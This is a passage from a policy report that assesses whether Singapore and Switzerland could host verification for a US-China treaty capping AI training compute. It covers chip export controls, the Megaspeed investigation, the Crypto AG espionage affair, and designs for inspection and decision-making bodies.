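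Neutrality was not the main cause of most of the successes either. Norway was an American ally in both of its cases, and the OPCW relies on laboratories in countries of every political alignment. Neutrality probably mattered most in Vienna, where the blocs needed somewhere to meet, and it may have helped Sweden to lead the seismologists. Singapore and Switzerland could most safely offer a building for meetings, an early trial of the equipment, and a laboratory that takes the same tests as its American and Chinese counterparts.

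Neutral guards in the checking rooms of American and Chinese data centres would be closer to the inspectors at Manpo. One important advantage is that the other side would already hold hashes of the data centre's traffic, whereas the inspectors in Korea saw only the papers their hosts chose to show them. A guard could report a missing or altered record without needing the host's cooperation or a majority vote. But if the host locked the guard out, a neutral government could do little more than complain to the United Nations, as Sweden did in 1954.

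## What can Singapore contribute, and do both sides trust it?

Singapore's government has promoted the country as neutral ground for AI since at least October 2024. A minister set out that aim at a conference that Huawei helped to organise (Chia, 2024, *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*). In November 2026 the United States named Singapore as one of five countries from which AI chips were especially likely to reach China illegally. Two weeks later a senior US official said he wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. China's opinion of Singapore is harder to establish.

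### A convenor and a testbed

In a September 2026 Business Times article, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, Zac Richardson and Miro Plueckebaum of the Singapore AI Safety Hub proposed a larger role for Singapore. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just backed placing outside auditors inside their companies. Richardson and Plueckebaum welcomed this, but did not think companies could police themselves while safety conflicts with profit. They argued that the world could coordinate the pace of AI development if rivals had methods they all trusted for verifying an agreement. They said Singapore could help by bringing the parties together and serving as a testbed for these methods.

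That is a proposal. Singapore now has a series of conferences, a scheme for software testers and many data centres that companies built for other purposes.

Singapore's AI safety conferences are a good start for a convenor. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in AI safety. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article by officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries. The meeting coincided with a conference of some 8,500 people (Teo 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*), which probably made it easier to gather the experts. The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety met in Singapore again in May 2026.

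A list of research topics is much easier to agree on than a treaty because it does not commit anyone to limit anything. But the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban also started with technical questions and had no power over any state. The Exchange could similarly set up a permanent group on network taps and re-computation, if both Chinese and American engineers joined.

Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, has gone further than most heads of state in discussing slowing AI development. He said in a speech that taking thirty years to reach superintelligence instead of twenty was "not as crazy an idea as it might seem" (Istana's *Transcript of speech by President at the Asia Tech x Singapore*). The presidency is largely ceremonial, so his speech does not commit the government. He has also called for a "coalition of the willing" to build guardrails for AI (Damazo-Santos,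 2025). Such a coalition could start quickly, but it would do little for a treaty between the United States and China unless both were willing to join.

### Who would do the testing?

American and Chinese AI companies both have staff in Singapore. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened an office there in 2024 and committed S$300 million ($234 million) to the local AI industry in May 2026. Google DeepMind has opened a laboratory, Anthropic has been hiring and the Chinese company Tencent has expanded. A test site could therefore recruit people who know either country's systems. But many of these staff adapt finished models for customers and may know little about the huge training runs that a treaty would limit.

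Singapore is also trying to build a profession of independent AI testers. In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, announced a programme to accredit testing companies. It was due to start by the third quarter of the year, according to the government's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). In a separate trial scheme, testers have already examined 30 applications from 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, 2026). One was a chatbot that junior hospital doctors use to look up clinical guidelines.

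This experience is only partly relevant to a treaty, because a hospital wants the tester to find the faults in its chatbot, while a state that hides training inside computing it has declared as inference wants the tester to fail. Anthony Tung, a professor at the National University of Singapore, told The Business Times that accreditation shows that a tester is competent within a defined field, but does not prove that an AI system is safe.

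The programme would be more useful for verification if applicants had to pass the previous section's proficiency test on recorded workloads. Singapore's national AI safety institute, at Nanyang Technological University, could help design the test.

Accredited testers could also help set the pace of AI development. In The Business Times' *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons*, Tung suggests that companies should release new capabilities only as fast as accredited testers can assess them. A shortage of testers would then slow releases, and a country could speed them up by training more testers. Companies would have a reason to press for easier accreditation, so the examiners would need to be independent of them.

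### Plenty of room for a trial, but not for a shared site

Singapore has more than 70 data centres with a total capacity of over 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore to tighten data centre rules*. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, since ZDNET's *Singapore looks to boost AI with plans for quantum computing* (2024) also reports them.

A joint trial would need very little of this capacity. The trial described earlier used 1,000 American chips and 1,000 Chinese ones, each in their home country. If all of them were in Singapore, they would draw about 2 megawatts, or 1/700 of the country's total. The national telecoms company Singtel and Nvidia have set up a centre where businesses can test AI projects on Nvidia's latest chips. The American company Equinix has opened a 20-megawatt data centre and plans to add a research facility in 2027. The Straits Times' *Singapore’s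 first data centre under stricter green rules is open* says researchers will be able to spend up to a year there testing cooling systems and batteries in a working building. A verification project could test network taps and power meters in the same way. But China would learn little from a site that had only Nvidia chips, and Washington might object to Huawei engineers working next to Nvidia's newest products.

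Singapore could not host a large shared site where both powers trained their models, because the 800 megawatts needed for 800,000 chips would be more than half of its present data-centre capacity. In 2024 the government aimed to add at least 300 megawatts in the near term and another 200 through green energy. Land and water are also scarce, and the country allowed no new data centres for three years before 2022. Tan Kiat How, a minister responsible for digital infrastructure, says the ambition is "not maximum compute" but "maximum value from compute" (The Business Times' *Singapore to prioritise high-value AI infrastructure*).

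### The Megaspeed investigation

Companies order far more AI chips through Singapore than they use there. The country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the others go straight from the factory to another country. This trade brings in business, but also makes it easier for buyers to hide where the chips end up.

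In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including the Singapore-based cloud computing company Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about computer servers. Around June the investigators learned that US export officials were also interested in Megaspeed and wanted to check that its equipment was where it should be, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. An on-site inspection took place that month. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed at about the same time (Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*).

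The Singaporeans had trouble getting evidence from abroad. They believed that the American server maker Super Micro had taken part in the transactions, but received very little help from it. They also asked the US authorities for information, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that "not all of it was forthcoming". Treaty auditors could have the same problem, even in a host country that wanted to help.

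In November 2026 the case became a scandal at Nvidia, after reports linked its chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect that the former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. A week later, on 16 November, the US government announced new export rules.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, and took effect on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two main restrictions.

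Companies now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives monthly reports on the sales. Singtel, a Singaporean company, is not exempt, so it needs licences that an American competitor operating in Singapore does not.

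The other concerns renting and applies worldwide. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in South-east Asian data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

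- An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the rate used in earlier examples, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. That threshold would therefore work well in a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but would be too loose for one with a cap of 10²⁴. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, but a customer could still rent fewer chips than the threshold from each of several unconnected companies.

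Exporters also have to get records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

Wong responded on 17 November that Singapore could "facilitate checks by the US government" but was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries" (The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole* (2026)). On 23 November the United States moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The next day Wong said the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed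 probe continues*).

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the US wanted the country "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* also quotes him as saying that knowing where a chip is "answers only half the question", because someone on the other side of the world may be using it.

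### Is Singapore learning to verify, or enforcing for Washington?

Much of what Singapore is now doing would be useful in a compute treaty. Its officials have received foreign inspectors at a data centre, and are trying to establish who really used the chips Megaspeed bought. Wong says the government knows "exactly how they are deployed within data centres in Singapore", which, if true, would be the beginning of a national chip registry. But he admits that Singapore lacks full information about where rerouted chips end up.

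Singapore may also gain better legal tools. In September 2026 the government introduced a bill to set security and resilience requirements for the largest data centres and cloud providers. The bill is meant to prevent disruption and save resources, but a later amendment could require operators to register their chips. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong says the government is also reviewing its regulations and monitoring to keep illegal trade out (CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*).

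Still, the chip rule will give Singapore only some of the experience it would need to help verify a treaty. The monthly reports go to BIS and list the product, the quantity and the companies involved. They need not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not use them to identify an individual chip. The rule also covers who is using the chips, whereas treaty inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing. The rule does not give Singapore's engineers experience with network taps or re-computation either.

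There is a case that Singapore is becoming an arm of US policy. The checks are meant to keep computing power from China, and American officials write the rules and decide whom to inspect. China has no equivalent right. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country coordinates with it on enforcement, so Singapore's companies could find it harder to buy chips if Singapore turned away US inspectors. Helberg has promised that "trustworthy entities" will keep their access, but that doesn't reassure those whom Washington distrusts.

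Wong's distinction between facilitating checks and enforcing foreign law matters. Singapore investigates breaches of its own laws and leaves the United States to penalise breaches of American ones. But the distinction will matter little to a Chinese company that loses its rented chips after an inspection by either government.

Evidence also suggests that Singapore is not simply Washington's agent. It publicly complained about the lack of American help with its investigation, and the United States does not fully trust it either, having put it on the list of risky countries along with its neighbours.

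A data-centre standard based on the November rule might not last. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the new rule appears to assert wider authority than before. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals, which surprised companies that had thought the rentals were legal, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Washington has also changed its policy on sales, approving shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

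Singapore would do better to write a standard that measures the same things in every data centre, whoever owns it. The standard could cover the number of chips, their location, power use and the share of time they spend on training, and leave each government to decide which customers it objects to. American and Chinese engineers could then test the measurements. Singapore could also offer Chinese officials a visit to a data centre on the same terms as the Americans, with the operator's consent. Until it does something like this, the checks are better evidence of cooperation with the United States than of neutrality.

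The US-led declaration on AI supply chains, which Singapore signed and China did not, supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. A small trading country has good reason to join an arrangement that protects its imports, and doing so would not stop it from hosting talks. The licensing rule matters more because the United States can use it to pressure Singapore in any future dispute.

### What does Beijing think?

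Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept Singapore as a host for verification. The best available guide is its treatment of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta that December for $2 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the companies to unwind the sale. Ang explains that Beijing claimed jurisdiction because Manus still had operations in China.

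The order concerned the sale of a company and did not directly address arms control. But it suggests that China would not consider an AI model beyond its control just because the model was in Singapore. Any agreement on a neutral data centre would have to state who could give orders about the models inside, and China would have to sign it, because Singapore could not settle the question through its own law.

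Staffing could be difficult for similar reasons. An executive Ang interviewed said researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave China without telling the government. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Under such a ban, a Singaporean assessor would need an exemption to test the American models that mattered most.

Chinese companies continue to invest in Singapore, so Beijing evidently tolerates it as a place to do business, but trusting it with the weights of a leading Chinese model would be a much bigger step. The suspicions about the former Megaspeed executive, true or not, also make Washington less likely to accept the site. Having American and Chinese AI companies in Singapore helps with recruitment, but it also gives intelligence officers from both countries a reason to be there.

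### Which jobs fit best?

Singapore is best suited to be a meeting place. Companies from both sides already work there, scientific meetings are already held there, and neither side would have to reveal anything secret. If talks failed or one side came to distrust Singapore, the parties could easily move them elsewhere.

A test site is the next best choice, as long as it uses public models and both sides bring equipment. An American company could run the site most easily, because US-headquartered users are exempt from the new licences, but China would then have little reason to trust it. A site under Singaporean control would need American permission for its Nvidia chips. How quickly Washington granted that permission, and whether it accepted Huawei chips in the same building, would be an early sign of how much independence it would allow.

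Singapore could also provide one of the laboratories that analyse a disputed workload. US pressure would do less damage in this role, because a second laboratory abroad would repeat the analysis. China might accept a civilian institute more easily than DSO, the defence organisation with an OPCW-designated laboratory. Either would first have to pass the test on recorded workloads.

Hosting a small neutral data centre would be the hardest of these jobs. Singapore has enough electricity for a few racks of computers to run the checks, and probably enough skilled people. Like any other host, it would still have to show that it could keep out American and Chinese spies. With a second site abroad, neither government could block every check by putting pressure on Singapore.

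A treaty could exempt the neutral data centre from the chip rule and let each power bring its own computers. Singapore's banks, universities and cloud companies would still need American chips, so Washington could put pressure on Singapore without interfering with the data centre.

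## What can Switzerland contribute, and do both sides trust it?

Switzerland has a firmer legal claim to neutrality than Singapore and a longer record of helping governments that refuse to talk to each other. But American and German intelligence used a Swiss company for decades to sell rigged cipher machines to foreign governments. Anyone considering storing AI secrets in Switzerland would have to weigh both.

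### What neutrality requires

The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out what a neutral state must do when other states are at war. FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026), a page by the Swiss foreign ministry, lists the main duties:

- stay out of the war;
- give neither side military support, such as weapons from state stocks;
- treat both sides equally when private companies export military equipment;
- let neither side use its territory.

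In return, the warring states must respect Switzerland's borders. The government decides the rest as a matter of policy, including whether to join sanctions and how closely to work with NATO.

The law of neutrality could cause trouble for a large shared data centre. Suppose the United States and China each kept 400,000 chips in Switzerland and then went to war. If either used its chips for military work, Switzerland would be letting a warring state use its territory and would probably have to stop the work. The site might also become a target. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attackers struck data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the computing there supported the other side's military. A small site that only repeats old computations would be easier to justify legally, since it helps neither army.

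### Messages and meeting rooms

"Good offices" are the help a third state gives to parties in a dispute. Switzerland often provides them as a protecting power, looking after one state's affairs in another after the two have broken off relations, if all the states involved agree. The FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* lists eight such mandates as of December 2024, including one for Russia in Georgia and one for Georgia in Russia. During the Second World War, Switzerland held more than 200 mandates for 35 states.

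Switzerland's mandate in Iran continued even after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, the Swiss foreign ministry said its channel between Washington and Tehran "operates in both directions", according to Reuters' *US Iran diplomatic channel remains open Switzerland says* (2026). The ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left Tehran by land on 11 March, but the ministry kept the channel open from outside Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*.

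If a crisis stopped inspections between the United States and China, Switzerland could probably still pass notifications and hashes between them. Swiss guards in the checking rooms, like the embassy staff, might have to leave.

Switzerland also provides places to talk. American and Iranian delegations held indirect talks in Geneva through Omani negotiators two days before the war. In June, Vice President JD Vance joined a meeting with Iran, Qatar and Pakistan at a resort above Lake Lucerne, according to The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026). Vance said afterwards that Iran had agreed to let the IAEA visit its nuclear sites. Iran's foreign ministry replied that no visit to the bombed sites was scheduled, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Foreign Ministry Says No Visit Scheduled for UN Inspectors* (2026) reports. Even a good host can't prevent that kind of dispute, so negotiators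 on compute would need to put in writing exactly which rooms and records inspectors may see.

### The summit and the Swiss model

Geneva will host the fifth international summit on AI governance on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the federal communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, ran CERN, a particle physics laboratory that belongs to many states, from 2016 to 2025.

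The Swiss government offers Switzerland as a place to discuss AI in both BAKOM's description of the summit and the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the January press release confirming that the government wanted to host the event. Neither text mentions compute verification.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, and recommends that the summit produce practical tools and not become "a universal treaty process". Some respondents thought Switzerland's advantage lay more in the credibility of its institutions, such as its financial regulator, than in its neutrality. The argument applies well to verification, because a foreign government that kept secrets in a Swiss building would depend on Swiss courts and auditors every day, but on the law of neutrality only in a war.

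Daniel Stauffacher, who founded the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, goes further in his own paper and proposes binding rules for AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and are far more capable than earlier ones. The rules would be the same for American, Chinese and European models, so he thinks rivals could negotiate them. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold, but none of the three layers of his scheme includes inspectors to check that states respect it.

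His threshold would be easier to verify than the strictest proposals. A site would need about 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and about 79,000 to reach 10²⁷. Sites of those sizes are close to or above the size that satellites can reliably find. Measuring capability would be harder, because someone would have to test the models.

Switzerland's most useful technical contribution so far may be Apertus, a language model from its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, which have published the weights, training data and methods. Digital Watch reports that Alexandre Fasel, the state secretary who promoted Switzerland as a host for digital embassies, presented Apertus at Davos as one of the services the country could offer those it hosts, along with access to a supercomputer in Lugano.

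Apertus would suit the joint trial of verification equipment described earlier because the model is fully public. American or Chinese engineers could run part of the published training recipe behind a network tap, secretly change the data or code, and see whether the other side notices. BAKOM is inviting organisations to hold events in the months before the summit, and a small demonstration like this would be an inexpensive way to put verification on the agenda.

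Apertus also gives Switzerland a stake in where a treaty sets its cap. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Swiss universities have trained a model at six times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would bar them from training another of that size, so Switzerland would be hosting checks on a rule that also restricted its own researchers.

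### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines in Switzerland from the 1950s, and foreign governments bought them to keep their messages secret. American intelligence first exploited the company with the consent of its Swedish owner. American and West German intelligence became its joint owners in 1970, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020) identifies the American owner as the CIA.

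The company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption the agencies could break with realistic effort. Customers could not detect the weakness in everyday use because messages still decrypted correctly. According to Swissinfo, intercepted messages influenced the hostage crisis in Iran that began in 1979. The same crisis led to Switzerland's mandate to represent the United States in Tehran.

In February 2020 journalists published parts of a secret history of the operation that American intelligence had written. The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, or GPDel, which oversees the intelligence services, then questioned 32 current and former officials. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) sets out what it found:

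- Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it was exporting weak machines.
- It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the encryption too. Later it obtained this knowledge with American consent, which makes the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what the company did.
- It told neither its ministers nor the federal police, who investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and had to stop without establishing who owned it. The first defence minister to learn of the operation did so in 2019.
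- Between 2011 and 2014 the intelligence service destroyed files that it should have kept.
- The cooperation was legal. In 2020 Swiss law still allowed a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, as long as it did so together with Swiss intelligence.

The delegation warned that Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign agencies a reason to use them as cover.

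In its official reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss Federal Council disputed some of the criticism. It maintained that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility and that hardly any other state had reacted. It also saw no breach of the Hague Conventions. The lack of protest is weak evidence that Switzerland's credibility was intact, because a government that had relied on the machines would gain little by admitting it publicly and could buy its next ones elsewhere.

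For a verification site, secrecy within the Swiss government is as worrying as the espionage. A Swiss minister could honestly assure China that nobody had tampered with the equipment and still be wrong, as ministers would have been about Crypto AG for 26 years. The treaty should forbid Swiss intelligence from running joint operations at the site or with its suppliers. Neither side could easily check compliance, so the treaty could not rely on this ban.

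The delegation believes the machines Crypto AG supplied to the Swiss authorities were sound. One important reason is that Swiss officials could examine them and even influence their design. The United States and China should have the same rights over any device that a neutral state supplies. Their engineers would help design it and take apart samples they picked at random. Because inspection can miss sabotage inside a chip, each side should also build its own copy and compare the results. A saboteur would then have to corrupt both copies in the same way. Cankaya's network tap already meets much of this standard, since the prover recalculates every hash that leaves it.

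### Sanctions, arms and the neutrality vote

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. Opponents considered this a breach of neutrality and launched a popular initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from adopting sanctions that the UN had not adopted, and from most military cooperation unless the country was under attack or about to be. Moscow urged the Swiss to vote for it, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected the initiative.

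The result matters for a compute treaty because the initiative would have almost always kept Switzerland from imposing sanctions on the United States or China, which can both veto UN sanctions. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the government would continue to decide case by case (The Korea Times, *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*, 2026). If China attacked Taiwan, Switzerland might join Western sanctions that stopped deliveries of Chinese equipment to a verification site. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to demand an exemption in advance.

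In November voters also approved easier arms exports to 36 partner countries, even during a conflict, by a narrower majority of 54.3% (The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*). The partners are Western and include the United States, according to Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*. Exports must still be compatible with neutrality, so Switzerland could not legally arm only the American side in a war with China. But the choice of partners shows that Switzerland considers the security of Western countries close to its own.

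Russia's ambassador said in December 2025 that Swiss neutrality no longer existed, according to *Supporters of Easing Swiss Arms Exports Rules Win at Referendum* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Moscow has partly acted on this view. In 2022 it rejected Switzerland's offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, citing the sanctions. But in 2024 Switzerland was still representing Russia in Georgia. So a government may denounce a neutral state and still use it, at least for services that involve little risk. Storing the weights of its best AI models there would be far riskier.

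### How Washington and Beijing might see it

Switzerland has represented US interests in Tehran since 1980, and its intelligence service secretly cooperated with the United States for years. This record gives the United States plenty of reason to trust Switzerland, but it also gives China reason to be cautious.

China's view of Switzerland is less clear, but it has been willing to meet the United States there. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and negotiated a tariff truce there a year later. Neither meeting required China to leave secret material with the Swiss, so the meetings are better evidence that China accepts Geneva as a place for talks than that it trusts Switzerland as a custodian.

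Switzerland seems to have easier access to American chips than Singapore, because it is not among the five countries in the new US licensing rule, although Washington could add it. The rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies already applies in Switzerland. Some respondents to the summit consultation complained that the country has no production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. A few racks for a checking site would be affordable, but their owner would have to build the security for them from scratch.

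A host treaty might also have to pass a referendum. Parliament passed the arms export law in December 2025, and the vote on it took place more than 11 months later, after opponents had collected 58,767 valid signatures against it. A similar delay could be awkward for a treaty about technology that changes every few months. But a later government would find it hard to abandon a treaty that voters had approved.

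### Switzerland and Singapore together

| Criterion | Switzerland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neutral by law in wars; joined sanctions on Russia | Non-aligned by policy; helps US officials check for smuggled chips |
| Resistance to pressure | Outside the new US licensing list, but still needs American chips | Many companies need US licences to buy AI chips |
| Security | Unproven, and Crypto AG counts against it | Unproven, with both powers' companies and probably their spies present |
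| Power and chips | Enough for a small site; little certified AI computing | Over 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, but little room to grow |
| Staff | Universities that have trained a large model | Engineers from American and Chinese AI companies |
| Legal immunities | Long experience as a host; a referendum could delay a treaty | No treaty yet; China claimed authority over Manus after its move |

Switzerland is better suited to host a treaty's permanent offices and pass messages in a crisis. Singapore is better placed to test equipment, because companies that use American and Chinese systems already work there. Each could also provide a laboratory to repeat the other's analysis. In both countries, a civilian institute might suit China better than a defence laboratory such as Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory.

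Switzerland could also keep a third copy of the hashes from each side's data centres, which would require very little trust. If the prover's copy and the verifier's copy later disagreed, the Swiss copy would show which one had changed. A spy in the archive would learn almost nothing from the hashes alone. Storage would be cheap. For the company with 17 billion requests a day, one 32-byte hash per request comes to 544 gigabytes a day, or about 200 terabytes a year, which fits on about ten large hard disks. Singapore could keep another copy, so that a dispute would not depend on the honesty of one neutral archive.

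Hosting a neutral data centre is the role that would require Switzerland to prove the most, and the same is true of Singapore. Building one in each country would protect against a fire, a local scandal or a change of government, but less well against American pressure. If each country had a 10% chance of giving in to Washington during a crisis, and those chances were independent, the chance of both giving in would be only 1%. But both countries depend on American chips and both joined the sanctions on Russia, so whatever moved one might well move the other, and the chance of both giving in could be much closer to 10%. A second site in a country that depends less on the United States would give China more protection.

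## Who would run the regime and decide that a rule was broken?

If a Swiss or Singaporean laboratory reported that a recorded computation did not match its declaration, someone would have to decide whether a state had broken the agreement and how to respond. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would make both decisions together, even when one of them was accused.

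### Five ways to run it

| Model | Who inspects | Who votes | Who pays | Who can block a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China arrangement | Each side inspects the other | Nobody; each side draws its own conclusions | The two governments | Neither, but either can refuse access |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China | Either |
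| International agency, like the IAEA | The agency's own staff | A board of member states, usually by majority | All members | No single member, but the inspected state can refuse access |
| Certification of regulators, as in civil aviation | National regulators inspect companies; international auditors inspect the regulators | Member states | Members pay the auditors; each state pays its own regulator | A government that deceives the auditors |
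| Peer review, as with money laundering | Experts on loan from other members | Members, by consensus | Members | A few members acting together |

A purely bilateral arrangement needs no new organisation, but it excludes every other country and leaves nobody to settle a dispute if the two sides interpret the same evidence differently.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could build on one another. National regulators would approve and audit large training runs. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check that states followed them and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Finally, the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint project with companies.

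Belfield expects the agency to start small, as the IAEA did when its safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, which in 2024 included Singapore and many US allies but not China. That network would be a poor basis for an agency that had to inspect China, especially since the US-led project would make the agency's founders China's competitors. The international AI summits are a better starting point because China has taken part in them. Belfield suggests giving the summits a permanent secretariat, and Switzerland could offer to host it after the Geneva summit in 2027.

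Belfield contrasts his agency with an International AI Organisation, proposed by Robert Trager and others in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to inspect companies. The UN's civil aviation agency audits national authorities in much the same way, and this works because governments want their airlines to be safe. In a compute treaty, the government may itself cheat, and Cankaya assumes in his worst case that it colludes with all its companies. Certification would therefore suit countries with a few commercial data centres much better than it would suit the United States or China. Belfield regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, so one regime could inspect the two great powers directly and certify regulators elsewhere.

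Peer review is similarly limited because it is slow. In the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, experts from several members examine another country's laws and how well they work. The group publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks become more cautious with those countries. Chip sellers and cloud companies might react to a similar list for AI. But a review takes more than a year, far longer than a forbidden training run would need.

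### A treaty with two vetoes

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, in charge of a Coalition Technical Body. The council would set the budget, appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and approve challenge inspections. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change a compute cap immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

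MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. Two governments can act faster than a large assembly, as long as both fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

The arrangement works badly when one member accuses the other. Suppose the United States suspects a hidden data centre in China. Because a challenge inspection requires consensus, China would have to vote for the inspection of its own site. It would then have 24 hours to grant access and could reject individual inspectors. A finding that China had broken the treaty would apparently need China's vote as well. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It could play that role in a dispute between Brazil and India, but not in one between its own members. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule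 is better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting each power judge for itself. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and both would keep using their intelligence agencies. A state with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, an air strike. The council would review the attack, but an attacker with a seat on it could veto any criticism.

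Passing everything on to both governments would also endanger informants. The technical body is supposed to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it is not allowed to withhold information from the United States or China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster would have to hope that the rule protecting whistleblowers took priority. A government that shared intelligence about a Chinese site would have the same worry about its sources. An independent office in a neutral state could receive such reports and pass on only what inspectors needed, such as an address.

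Other countries would have little influence. The council could invite them to its debates, but it could amend the treaty without their votes. A Swiss university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

Taiwan presents a special difficulty because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there and China does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities, under an agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

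Separating findings of fact from decisions about punishment would be safer. A panel could have one American expert, one Chinese expert and three neutral experts whom both governments had accepted in advance, with four votes needed for a finding. If the American or Chinese expert voted against a finding, it would still pass if the other four supported it. The council could keep its veto over sanctions.

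The budget also needs protection, because a member that cannot stop an inquiry may be able to withhold its funding. The parties could deposit several years' funding in advance. Three years at the level of the IAEA's 2022 verification budget would be about $450 million.

### Could middle powers act first?

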